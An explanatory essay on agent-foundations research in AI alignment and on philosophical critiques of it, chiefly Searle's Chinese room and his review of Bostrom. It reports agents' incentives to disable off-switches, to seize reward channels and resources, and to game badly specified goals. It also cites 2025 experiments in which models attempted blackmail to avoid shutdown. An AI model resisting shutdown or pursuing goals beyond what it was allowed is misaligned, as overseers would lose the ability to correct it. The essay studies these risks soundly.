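# Philosophical critiques of agent-foundations research in AI alignment

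## What does agent-foundations research try to formalise?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers look for mathematical definitions of an agent, a goal and a good decision, and for theorems about them, in the hope that engineers could rely on the results when building systems far more capable than any person. They use probability theory, mathematical logic and the theory of computation, and run few experiments. Nobody has yet developed a theory of this kind. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) likens the one he hopes for to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which specifies what a step-by-step procedure can compute.

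Philosophers have objected that this kind of mathematics leaves out whatever makes something a mind, and some people close to the field doubt that a general theory of agents exists. Judging either criticism requires some knowledge of what the mathematics contains.

### The 2014 agenda

The name "agent foundations" comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published in December 2014. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the institute first called the agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" and renamed it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning.

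The agenda starts from the premise that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system much smarter than people would therefore have an incentive to take resources that people are using and to resist anyone who tried to change it, even if it had no desire for power itself. This leaves designers with three jobs: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goal it has ("highly reliable agent designs"), to make it cooperate when programmers correct their inevitable mistakes ("error-tolerant agent designs"), and to find a way to state a goal worth pursuing ("value specification").

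Soares and Fallenstein argue that building and testing systems is not enough, citing a case from 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to design an oscillator. The winning design used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that result. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want researchers to understand what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. Explaining why it should work has to wait until the system exists, but work on stating the problem can begin now.

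Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon refuted this in 1950 by describing a program that searches a tree of moves and backtracks. No one can search the whole tree, but anyone who understands the full search knows what a practical shortcut is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory. They claim only that certain theoretical insights should come first where a mistake could kill people.

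### The formal agent

The object at the centre of all this is a spare one. An agent, in the formal sense, is a system that maps what it has observed to actions. The mapping is its *policy*, written $\pi$: for every possible history of observations (and of the agent's own earlier actions) the policy gives the next action. A *utility function* $U$ gives each complete course of events $\omega$ a number, higher for those ranked higher. If $P(\omega \mid \pi)$ is the probability of $\omega$ when the agent follows $\pi$, the score of a policy is its expected utility,

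$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid \pi)\, U(\omega),$$

and the ideal agent follows a policy with the highest score.

A warehouse robot might have two routes to a shelf. The short route is worth 10 if the floor is dry and −20 if it is wet, because the robot falls. The long route is worth 4 either way. The floor is wet one day in five, and a sensor reads it correctly nine times in ten. The probabilities are therefore 0.72 for a dry floor read as dry, 0.08 for a dry floor read as wet, 0.18 for a wet floor read as wet, and 0.02 for a wet floor read as dry. A policy assigns one of the two routes to each of the two readings, so there are four policies.

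| Route when the sensor reads "dry" | Route when it reads "wet" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| short | short | 4.00 |
| long | long | 4.00 |
| short | long | 7.84 |
| long | short | 0.16 |

The third row comes from 0.72 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) + 0.26 × 4 = 7.84. A robot that ignores its sensor gets 4 whichever route it prefers, so the sensor is worth 3.84 to a robot that uses it well.

The usual justification for scoring policies by an average of this sort is a family of theorems, the best known by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which show that anyone whose preferences meet a few plausible conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Critics dispute the conditions one at a time. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who runs one of the field's longest-lived programmes, thinks this misses the point. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she treats the theorems as evidence rather than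 proof, and puts more weight on what people have built with expected utility, such as control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory.

In the example the probabilities came from nowhere. A general theory has to say where an agent that begins in ignorance gets them, and the standard answer is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Its rule for choosing the action $a_k$ at step $k$ is

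$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, not a utility function, and each $q$ is a program that could be the environment. The last sum runs over the programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. It weights each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. This formalises Occam's razor by favouring shorter programs, so that a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step $m$, and the alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may send and pick the best action at every step. No computer can run AIXI, because the sum over programs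 is uncomputable.

### Four problems of reliability

Soares and Fallenstein list four topics under reliable design. Each concerns a way in which a formula of this kind does not fit a machine that is part of the physical world.

**Realistic world-models.** AIXI descends from a problem Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964, in which a predictor outside an environment receives one bit from it each turn and has to guess the next. Any computable environment may be the true one. For a machine inside the world, the only candidates are environments that contain the machine, and nobody knows how to specify that set or define simplicity within it. A second difficulty is that AIXI's reward is one of its inputs, so an agent that scores well by this standard is likely to seize control of the input channel. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to score the world itself, for instance by the amount of diamond in it.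 But then the designers state the goal in terms of atoms while the agent's model of the world is some learned program, perhaps of quantum physics, and somebody has to identify which parts of the program represent atoms.

**Decision theory.** To rank its actions an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each of them. A deterministic program will take only one, so what are the others supposed to mean? Consider two copies of one program in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the agent holds its twin's move fixed, defecting gains 1 in either case. Yet the copies cannot differ, the payoffs of 3 and 0 never occur, and the live options are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Standard causal reasoning recommends defection all the same. Soares and Fallenstein want a method that respects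 such logical links, and they admit how unclear the links are: what if the twin runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the agent's move only 98% of the time? (Functional decision theory, a later proposal from the same circle, has the agent choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.)

**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Suppose a complicated machine in a box drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles doubt about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that reasoners see all the consequences of what they know, so anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball comes out. Real reasoners can have the blueprint and still have to guess. One approach is to assign probabilities to sentences of logic, as if over worlds in which the mathematics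 turned out differently, and to rule out each such world when a contradiction is found in it. The starting probabilities are hard to choose. Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no program can even approximate it. MIRI's later work on logical induction partly addresses the problem.

**Reasoning about successors.** A system might become highly capable by rewriting itself or by building something smarter. Safety would then depend on how the original system judged its successor. The original cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, since if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It has to trust the successor on the general grounds that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument, because a sufficiently strong, consistent formal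 system cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. They anticipate the reply that real systems will use probabilities rather than formal proof, and report that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics.

### Correction and the choice of goal

The other two parts of the agenda are shorter and further from solution. Error tolerance centres on *corrigibility*, a disposition to let programmers make corrections. If an agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 0 from being shut down, any policy that disables the off-switch scores higher than one that leaves it alone. In the formalism, an "incentive to resist" is just this difference in score. If the designers instead make shutdown worth 12, the agent does best when it shuts itself down. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" balances the two sides exactly, which Soares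 and Fallenstein consider a partial solution. They think penalties for deceiving the programmers are no better, since a capable agent could still mislead them in ways not covered by whatever definition of "deception" the penalty used.

Value specification concerns the utility function itself. A system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because its goal left out the unspoken condition "without doing anything bad". Even a system that can work out what its makers meant may not act on it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Learning values from examples can also fail. If a system learns from scenes of happy people marked "good" and suffering people marked "bad", the simplest lesson may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the system could satisfy that with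 animatronic dolls.

### When the agent is inside its world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, later recast the agenda around the contrast between two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy is a robot in the real world and an *embedded agent*, which means she is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it. She has no clean input and output channels, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same material as everything around her.

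Each of these facts creates a problem for the formal definition. "Choose the action with the highest score" presupposes a function from actions to scores, but Emmy has no such function, only a world in which her action is one more fact. Bayesian learning assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but Emmy's head is too small to store even one complete hypothesis. If she improves herself, she must ensure that her goals survive the change. If she searches for good plans, the search may create parts of her that pursue their own aims.

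If an agent knows that it will not take an action, the action has probability 0, and the formula for what would follow from it, $P(B \mid A) = P(B \,\&\, A)/P(A)$, gives 0/0, which is undefined. A similar problem arises when an agent reasons by logical proof. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only money matters. Its program searches for proofs about what each choice yields. If it finds a proof that the five yields more than the ten, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If this sentence had a proof, the search would find it and the agent would take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true because the agent gets 5, and the second half would be true because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.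 The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem of 1955 states that a system able to prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the five dollars, so more reasoning leads to the mistake instead of preventing it.

Researchers continue to study how AIXI fails in Emmy's position. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers two AIXIs in one world. AIXI considers only environments below a certain level of computability, and AIXI itself is above that level, so neither agent's hypotheses include its actual environment, which contains the other agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation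 of mind from matter, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail, and the paper reports results both for and against the repaired agent.

### The philosophers' words

Five terms from the philosophy of mind run through the objections.

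*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them. A clerk who knows no Latin can still alphabetise Latin index cards. *Semantics* is what symbols mean. "Snow" and "Schnee" are spelled differently but mean the same thing. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and has no special connection to intending. A belief that the bank opens at nine is about the bank, even if the bank closed for good last week. *Consciousness* here means felt experience, such as the pain you feel just after a reflex pulls your hand from a hot stove. *Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing and avoidance, so an octopus or a computer could be in pain if something inside it played that role.

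The definition of the formal agent uses none of these words. Replacing "wet" and "dry" with 0 and 1 in the robot's program changes no figure in the table. The calculation does not require the robot to understand what a floor is, or to feel anything bad when it falls. Critics object to this lack of understanding and feeling. John Searle, for example, argues that handling symbols by rule never amounts to understanding them.

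The omission is deliberate. Kosoy says she studies agents because the risks that concern her come from systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan, and she informally defines an intelligent agent as a system that does those things. In his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo adds that asking in everyday language what it means to have "goals" or "understanding" lets everyone join the discussion but makes the questions intractable. Yet the defenders' own prose is full of mental words. Soares and Fallenstein write of agents that deceive, manipulate and trust. "Incentive" is easy to translate into the formalism, as the off-switch showed, but they concede that they have no such translation for "corrigibility". A critic can fairly ask of each word whether the mathematics captures the concept or only uses the same name.

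### Who does this work now

MIRI, which named the field, has largely left it. By its own account, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, shifted to an engineering-heavy programme between 2017 and 2020, and later turned to policy and communications. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available as AI advanced. Senior staff considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella but decided against it. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) describes a communications team and a governance team that work towards an international halt to the race for superintelligence, and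 briefly mentions "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

The work continues in small groups. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads Dovetail, which won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Dovetail's call for applicants (2025) offered ten-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics, some extendable to a year, in a team of roughly four to six plus two leaders. According to *Our research agenda*, one of Dovetail's bets is to formalise mathematically the arguments that AI threatens human survival, which so far are only conceptual. Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave, and does not aim to build a provably safe machine. The field is also hard to enter. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) says that participants in the first fellowship spent most of their time getting up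 to speed, as an earlier group of his had done. In *About this wiki*, Altair calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" and warns that most researchers would accept very few statements about it without changes.

Kosoy's programme is the other main centre. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in which one could prove an AI design aligned under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. One would then have to check that the assumptions hold in the real machine. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, lists two group members, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, and spending of about $400,000 in the past year. The appeal raised nothing, but ARIA and Britain's AI Security Institute support her.

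AIXI ignores every limit on computing power, which Kosoy names first among its faults. In *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), she returns to predicting the next symbol in a sequence and looks for efficient algorithms for highly repetitive sequences. In July, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) extended the framework to other measures of sequence complexity, and in September, *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examined the tradeoff between a predictor's speed and the richness of the class of patterns it can capture. Kosoy discloses that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the first paper outside its introduction, working from her notes and proof sketches, and that she checked the result.

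## If a program understands nothing, can it still be dangerous?

John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to make a machine understand anything. In 2014 he concluded that people need not fear that superintelligent computers will set out on their own to destroy humanity. Most of those who replied were willing to set aside the question of whether machines understand anything, but denied that a lack of understanding would rule out this danger.

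### The Chinese room

The first argument comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them too. He doesn't object to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His example of strong AI was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and leaves angrily without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about restaurants.

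Searle imagines doing the program's job himself, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules, in English, for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and they call the symbols he hands back "answers".

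Suppose the programmers become so good at writing rules, and Searle at following them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

When Searle answers the Chinese questions, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running it is not sufficient for understanding. The argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, so it applies to any program. Searle insists that the computer has no understanding at all, like his car, rather than a partial understanding like his grasp of German.

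### The system and the robot

Before publishing, Searle tried the example on AI researchers at several universities, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. Researchers at Berkeley gave the *systems reply*. They granted that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but argued that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room. Everything in the system would then be in the man, and Searle argued that he would still understand no Chinese.

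A defender can say that the man's head now holds two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that they are nothing alike, because the English one connects "hamburgers" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right outputs, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough. Searle adds that someone could describe digestion as information processing, in which case his stomach would understand things too.

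The weak point is the step from what the man understands to what the system understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by Cole that challenges this step. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. If they all thought only in Chinese, it would not follow that Cole fails to understand English. Searle's memorising man is meant to block this kind of reply, since he contains the whole system instead of being a part of it. Neither thought experiment settles the remaining dispute over whether a man could contain an understanding that is not his own.

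According to the *robot reply*, from Yale, the room lacks understanding because it is isolated from the world. A computer would understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs that could move about, hammer nails and eat. Searle first objects that this abandons the thesis he is attacking, because it requires causal contact with the world as well as the handling of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He is still following rules about shapes and understands no more than he did in the room.

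Searle's answer does not change what the robot does. The robot still hammers nails, and it would still injure anyone whose hand was in the way. His 1980 example therefore includes a machine that acts on the world without understanding anything, although he was not writing about danger.

Other critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining the man operating a network of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He agrees that if such a simulator were put in a robot that behaved just like a person, people could not resist crediting the robot with a mind. But he thinks they would stop once they learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

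Searle still accepts that machines can think, because a brain is a machine and it thinks. He allows that someone might build another thinking machine from different materials, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll. But he denies that a program alone could produce thought, since the same program can run on water pipes.

Thirty years later, Searle redescribed the result as showing that a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument does not directly support this change. Someone could hold that a program produces understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog but no grasp of language. The change matters because his argument about superintelligence relies on consciousness.

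### The review of *Superintelligence*

In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Floridi is a philosopher of information, and Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom argues that a machine far better than humans at science and planning might take resources that people need and remove threats to itself, even if its only final goal were to calculate the digits of pi.

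Searle's case against this can be set out in six steps:

1. Superintelligent computers would be a danger all by themselves only if they set out to destroy us from motives of their own.
2. Only something conscious has real motives.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. The machines Bostrom fears are computers running programs, and they have nothing else that would make them conscious.
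5. So these machines have no real motives (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So they are not a danger all by themselves (from 1 and 5).

Premise 3 draws on the Chinese room and on Searle's claim that computation is observer-relative, so that a pocket calculator adds only for someone who interprets it as adding. Premise 4 reflects a comparison with hearts. Engineers used computer models to develop artificial hearts, but a model doesn't pump blood, whereas an artificial heart does because it duplicates the causal power of a real one. In the same way, an artificial brain would have to duplicate whatever in the brain produces consciousness, though perhaps in another material. A blogger who quotes the passage in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) dismisses the point about calculators as a quibble and thinks the heart comparison raises the real question, which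 is how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential.

In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an essay for The Hedgehog Review, Ned O'Gorman notes that an artificial heart duplicates one power of a real heart but not others, such as skipping a beat in terror. This is an awkward example for reassuring people about AI, because a dangerous machine would also need only some of the brain's powers. A computer model of a share trader sells real shares once someone connects it to an exchange, even though a computer model of a heart pumps no blood.

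Colin McGinn, another philosopher of mind, wrote to the magazine in 2014 to praise Searle's review for exposing confusions in talk about information. Peter Levine restates Searle's argument in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He says that nervous systems process information, as machines do, but also generate consciousness, which no machine does even slightly. He concludes that the best computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up, because they want nothing. Levine also considers an objection that Searle does not directly address, that consciousness might arise once information processing becomes complex enough. He answers that a mouse can feel fear and desire while his laptop cannot, which suggests that consciousness is something other than advanced processing.

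Searle also concedes in the review that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he sees no reason to care whether it is conscious. He does not think unconscious machines are harmless either, since he finds it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every human they recognise. He thinks consciousness matters when the worry is about a *malicious* superintelligence, because the malice would have to be real.

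Premise 1 overlooks a case between the killer robots, whose programmer wants people dead, and the malicious superintelligence, which itself wants people dead. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a system meant to cure cancer kidnaps test subjects. As with the killer robots, a conscious mind supplied the goal, but no mind chose the harm. Most of the replies concern this case.

### What the critics reject

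MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from January 2015, responds to both Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had called AI a tool and not a threat because building a machine with volition and intentions is enormously hard. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. Brooks doubts that engineers can build such a machine soon, while Searle doubts that a program is the kind of thing that can have intentions. But both assume that a machine must bear people ill will to threaten them. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) assumed much the same, writing that computers lack the capacity for malice and are not dangerous in the way that snakes and hired killers are. The snake example counts against this assumption, since snakes are dangerous but lack malice.

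MIRI rejects premise 1, and its reply does not depend on the others. Its main example comes from Searle, who had denied that IBM's Deep Blue literally played chess when it beat Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would want to know which positions the program tends to bring about and how good it is at reaching them. Knowing whether it counts as a chess player would not help them. Bostrom has in mind something like Deep Blue whose skill extends to arrangements of physical things in general.

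Deep Blue shows that skill without consciousness is possible, at least in a board game. As an example of harm without malice, MIRI points to Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In 2012 defective code led its algorithms to make millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes, costing the firm $440 million before tax. The algorithms efficiently did what their code specified, which was not what the programmers had intended. The same could happen in Searle's room. If the symbols he hands out were orders to sell shares, and somebody had copied one rule wrongly, he could ruin a firm without knowing he was trading. In *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014), a software engineer replied to Searle that machines can never want to destroy humanity, but that mistakes happen.

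Knight Capital is weaker evidence for Bostrom's larger claim. The algorithms did one narrow job, and they did not plan around anyone who might stop them. Most faulty programs simply fail. MIRI acknowledges that Bostrom also has to assume that a mismatch between the intended code and the actual code would not necessarily cripple the system.

In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell explains how a system could do harm while its code works as designed. He is concerned with the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means expected utility according to a function that people have specified. Like Soares and Fallenstein, he worries that the function may not match human values and that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources whatever its task. He adds that when an objective depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables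 a system controls, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

Suppose, for example, that a program divides 100 units of river water between farms, which receive $x$, and a town, which receives $y$, so that $x + y = 100$. Its designers care about both, and $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ would express what they want. That function is highest at an even split, where it equals $\sqrt{50} + \sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. But the designers forget the town and have the program maximize $\sqrt{x}$. The program then gives all the water to the farms, which scores only 10 on either function. The town gets none because the farms can use its share. Without this trade-off, the program would have no reason to raise or lower $y$, which is why Russell writes "often" and not "always". A program that understood thirst perfectly would still choose the same division if it were still maximizing $\sqrt{x}$.

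In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), Bill Hibbard objects to a different sentence, in which Searle writes that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes behind it are wrong. Hibbard argues that the danger lies in behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. This is a little unfair to Searle, whose sentence is about building an artificial brain, where the inner processes are what matter. Hibbard's objection works better against premise 1, because he lists dangers that require no malice. A computer might delude itself about what it observes, or it might alter the source of its approval, for instance by modifying the people who give it. People competing with one another might also use such machines carelessly. Searle could accept that last danger without changing his view, since people would be to blame.

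In the book, Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and in a note he says that he makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality". He adds that, contrary to Searle, it could, but that this seems irrelevant to his concerns. As MIRI points out, Searle mentions neither passage.

David Chalmers made a different argument in his 2010 paper on the singularity, four years before the review. A commenter quotes the relevant passage in *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum discussion. Chalmers believes that a system which copied our internal computational structure would also have our kind of mind, which contradicts premise 3. But he sets this disagreement aside by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. He argues that machines whose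 outputs seem superintelligent will transform the world whether or not they are "truly" intelligent.

Chalmers's definition of intelligence by outputs is a stipulation, so it cannot be false, but he cannot infer from it that an intelligent machine realises or resents anything. He still has to show that machines will produce such outputs. The same commenter also objects that Searle's contrast between a human being and a spell-checker on a laptop cannot show that no computational system could ever have psychological states.

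Olle Häggström concedes the most to Searle. He finds the Chinese room argument unconvincing, but grants it in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He notes that Searle has admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would have computational structures that function as beliefs and desires. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires, after the philosophers' "zombie", a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. A human can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so Searle must either accept that her duplicate can form the corresponding z-desire or withdraw his admission.

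Häggström's everyday example is a chess program that tunes itself by playing against its own earlier versions. It may come to value doubled rooks on the c-file whenever the pawns stand in a certain way, and it will then move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Calling this a z-desire does not help its opponent. The example answers Searle's phrase "on their own" more directly than Deep Blue does, since the preference for that file came from the tuning. The programmers still supplied the ultimate aim of winning, but this does not rebut Bostrom's argument, because people also gave his imagined machine its goal, such as making paperclips, and it harms them only as a means to that goal.

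Two of Searle's critics agree with him that machines don't think but still find his conclusion unhelpful. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi says that digital systems cannot think and are no cleverer than a toaster. He thinks the pressing problem is what our surroundings gradually enable them to achieve. In his published reply, Searle attacks Floridi's views on information but does not address this point. O'Gorman accepts that computers have no psychology, but he worries that people already behave as though they did. In his view, the danger lies in how people respond and would exist even if every premise after the first were true.

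### In Searle's defence

Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen defended Searle after Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, tried to refute the review. In *What your computer still can't know* (2016), Pietarinen argues that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot compute consequential information without involving someone's observations of its output. In his theory, information is a property of signs together with the minds that interpret them. He accuses both Bostrom and Floridi of tacitly assuming what he calls "universalism of meaning".

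If Pietarinen is right, a machine on its own contains no information, which supports premises 3 and 4. This view might even weaken the Knight Capital example. Searle argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that money exists only because people agree that it does, so a loss of $440 million depends on minds to interpret it. But the robotic knight on the giant chessboard needs no interpreter, and neither does a dry reservoir. To support premise 1, Pietarinen would have to show that large-scale physical harm also depends on an interpreter, and a theory of signs seems unlikely to show that.

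Venkatesh Rao offers a more direct defence in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He accepts a long list of dangers, including drones that kill more efficiently than guns, software updates that cause pile-ups, and trading algorithms that lose billions. He regards these as normal engineering risks that engineers can manage in the normal way. But he considers the *special* fear of AI, that a superintelligence with purposes of its own will turn on us, as senseless as a fear of ghosts.

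Rao argues that words such as "intelligence" and "intention" get their meaning from creatures that have experiences. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a bat, which is not true of a bridge. Before talking sensibly about a superhuman version of these traits, one would have to show that there is something it is like to be the machine, and then that its experience engages with reality more fully than ours does. Rao thinks that people who fear AI skip the first step. They take a measurable quantity, such as the number of moves a Go program looks ahead, extend the trend, call the result superintelligence, and then treat it as a mind without saying so. He objects that a printed bus timetable would also count as thinking a thousand moves ahead by that measure.

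Rao is willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that computers could have experience. He imagines a salamander whose brain cells are replaced one by one with equivalent circuits, and he sees no conclusive reason why its experience should disappear. But he sees no sign of any in GPT-3, the language model he discusses, because its training text does not give it a world to experience. (He thinks a robot with a body would be a better candidate.)

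The timetable is a fair warning that a rising score on one task does not show that a system is becoming more capable in general, though some writing about AI treats it as though it did. But Rao's argument has a gap where the replies to Searle are strongest. He counts a trading algorithm that loses billions as a normal risk. Russell worries about the same kind of fault, a program that does well by a badly chosen measure, in a system that is much better at planning. Being more competent would not give that system conscious experience. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers could still notice and fix failures as they normally do when the system scores higher by preventing the repair. Soares and Fallenstein think engineers could not, which is why they care about the off-switch.

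Rao has a possible answer, since he doubts that utility functions are a sensible way to describe beings with experience. But he defers that argument, and it would not apply to machines that have no experience. In the comments, a reader asked him about embodied AIs that could make plans, take initiative and invent technology, and whether nobody would ever build them, they would not want to crush humanity, or they would be unable to. In his essay, Rao considers a distinct alignment problem about as likely as finding that ghosts are real, but he does not choose among these reasons.

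### Agents without intentions

Lawyers have had to take a position on the same question because people are using AI agents. Some legal scholars hold that AI has no intentions and treat it as a hazard for that reason, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin do in their 2024 article "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions". On this approach, which Maarten Herbosch also explored in 2025, the law must decide which *people* should be held responsible for the harm an AI system does.

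Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, agree that the law can govern AI without assuming it has a mind, but think that holding people liable will not be enough. As AI agents run for longer and with less supervision, they make many decisions that no person reviews. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore want the law to place duties and penalties on the AI systems themselves. Their reasoning depends only on goals in the behavioural sense. If breaking a rule would raise a system's score by 5, and the expected penalty would lower it by 8, a competent system will keep the rule. They describe this logic as purely pragmatic and say it does not require AI systems to be conscious or sentient.

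A penalty can change a system's behaviour only if it reaches that system, but AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, which would hold the money and computing power that the systems need for their goals, so that a court would have something to take away. As evidence of the need, they cite experiments from 2025 in which AI models, under the right conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Searle would presumably say that the models in those experiments had no motives. That would be a good reason not to blame them, but the blackmail could still harm its victim.

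### Could something that understands nothing be competent enough?

The replies all assume that a machine could become extremely capable without understanding anything. Searle's room cannot show that this is wrong, because he stipulates that the man can follow rules to produce answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Anyone who hopes that machines will be safe because they are incompetent therefore needs a different argument.

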